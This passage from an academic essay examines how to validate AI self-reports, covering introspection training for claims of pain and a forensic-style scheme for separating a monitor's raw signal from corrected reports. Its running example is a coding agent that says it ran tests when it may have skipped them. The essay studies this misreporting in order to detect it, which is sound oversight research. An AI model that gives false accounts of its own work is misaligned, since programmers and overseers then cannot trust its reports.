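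Developers would also try to keep the training text from supplying the answer. They could remove passages about consciousness and feelings, or label them as likely to distort self-reports and later ask the model to answer in the style of the unlabelled text. When training on human ratings, they would discard any example in which the model described its feelings, so that training neither rewarded nor punished such claims.

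Some influence would remain, so Perez and Long propose a comparison with a control model. The control would learn to answer factual questions on similar topics but would get no training in introspection. Suppose the introspection-trained model has a 30% probability of saying it feels pain, and the control has a 10% probability. The odds are 0.43 and 0.11, a ratio of about 3.9. A ratio above 1 suggests that introspective evidence has made the claim more likely. Like dividing out the agent's starting odds, this calculation is meant to separate what introspection contributes from what the model would have said anyway.

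However, this ratio measures how much introspection training changed the answer. The likelihood ratio an outsider needs is how much more often the model outputs "yes" when it is in pain than when it is not. Estimating that would require cases in which someone already knew whether the model was in pain.

The main objection to Perez and Long's proposal to train models in introspection is that a model could learn to consult its internal states about its abilities and still rely on training text when asked about feelings. They would test generalisation by leaving whole categories of questions out of training, which could expose a narrow skill. But they can only score categories with known answers, so success would not show that the skill extends to pain. They also acknowledge that a model that had read nothing about pain might not understand questions about it, and that the training might create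 or change the states it was meant to reveal.

Zakharova raises a related doubt about whom the report describes. A person who feels pain cannot be wrong about whose pain it is, but Zakharova argues that a language model judges its states from public textual information that would equally support a judgement about another system. Such a model could correctly describe what models of its kind usually do without detecting anything about itself. Perez and Long's control comparison could reduce this problem only if the introspection training led the model to use a different source of information.

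Perez and Long also suggest testing how well a report withstands contrary evidence. An experimenter could show the model studies that claim to prove that AI systems are not conscious, and compare the change in its self-reports with the change in its other beliefs. They reason that people who stub a toe do not stop believing they are in pain when they hear a clever argument. A report that the model abandoned at once would probably rest on outside information. But a report that survived could come from an encapsulated monitor that detects the state, or it could be a trained phrase that the model produces whatever its state, so resistance to other beliefs is useful evidence only if the report is also shown to change with the state.

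The starting probability is in dispute. In a survey that Perez and Long cite, only 3% of consciousness scientists said that machines could never be conscious, while over two thirds answered "yes" or "probably yes". Observers who disagree this much would gain little from a conclusion that incorporated a developer's view. Each could instead apply a likelihood ratio to their own starting probability, if anyone could measure the ratio. No finite ratio would persuade somebody certain that the state does not exist, as an illusionist might be about phenomenal consciousness.

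### Keeping the raw report and the corrected one

A system can provide one report before its other beliefs correct it and another after, so a designer does not have to choose between independence and accuracy. Forensic laboratories have a similar procedure called *sequential unmasking*. As Thompson describes it, a DNA analyst first examines the crime-scene sample and records which genetic profiles could have contributed to it. The analyst then learns the profiles of people whose DNA was expected in the sample, such as the victim, and records a revised interpretation. The analyst sees the suspect's profile only after recording both interpretations.

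A developer could similarly save the coding agent's answer before the log enters its context, and a second answer afterwards. It would be safer to take the two answers from separate copies of the session, because a language model can become more confident in its earlier answer when that answer is in its context. An initial "I ran the tests" might therefore weaken the correction. The log can't have influenced the first answer, but the agent's general beliefs about itself may have. An internal measurement or an introspection adapter might get closer to the monitor's signal, provided the developer had tested it separately.

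Thompson also describes an arrangement in which one scientist, the case manager, knows the whole case and passes on only what the analyst needs. A fingerprint analyst might learn what surface a print came from but not that the suspect has confessed. By analogy, a developer could tell the monitor that a project uses an unusual test command and withhold the audit of how often the agent skips the tests. The agent would use the audit later, when it forms its overall conclusion.

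The record should state which beliefs changed the report and by how much. In the double-counting example, it would contain the monitor's signal, its likelihood ratio of 8, the starting probability of 0.8, the audit it came from, and the final probability of 0.970. A programmer who distrusted the audit could then substitute another starting probability. A starting probability of 0.2, for example, would give a final probability of 0.67 with the same signal.

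To fill in this record, the developer could run the session again without the audit and see how the answer changes. Asking the agent which beliefs influenced it would work poorly, since people and language models often fail to name what influenced their judgements.

Neither report is very useful as evidence until the developer has compared it with known cases. Suppose the developer collects 100 sessions in which the agent skipped the tests and 100 in which it ran them, and the monitor reports a skip in 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. The estimated likelihood ratio is 8, but with so few sessions the 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 to 14.5. The sessions should resemble those in which the programmer will use the report, and the developer would have to repeat the test after retraining the agent.

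The corrected report needs a further check, because it could do well on this test just by repeating a good belief. The developer can group the sessions by what the agent believed beforehand and calculate the ratio within each group. If the ratio were 1 both in sessions where the agent expected a skip and in sessions where it didn't, the report would add nothing to those expectations. A ratio well above 1 would show that the monitor still contributed information. Agolli's principle of Comparative Authority is a similar requirement for self-assessments.

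For most decisions about the repair, the agent should act on the corrected report, since it uses more of the available evidence. The raw report is more useful to someone combining several sources or looking for faults in the agent's beliefs. If the two reports begin to disagree more often, either the monitor or the beliefs may have become less accurate, and checking a sample of sessions can show which.

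Developers can apply only part of this to reports of pain. They can save the answers, vary the prompt and record the influence of training text. They can also test a model on states they have injected, where they know the right answer. But a likelihood ratio measured on injected concepts may not hold for pain, and nobody yet has a set of sessions in which a model is known to have been in pain.
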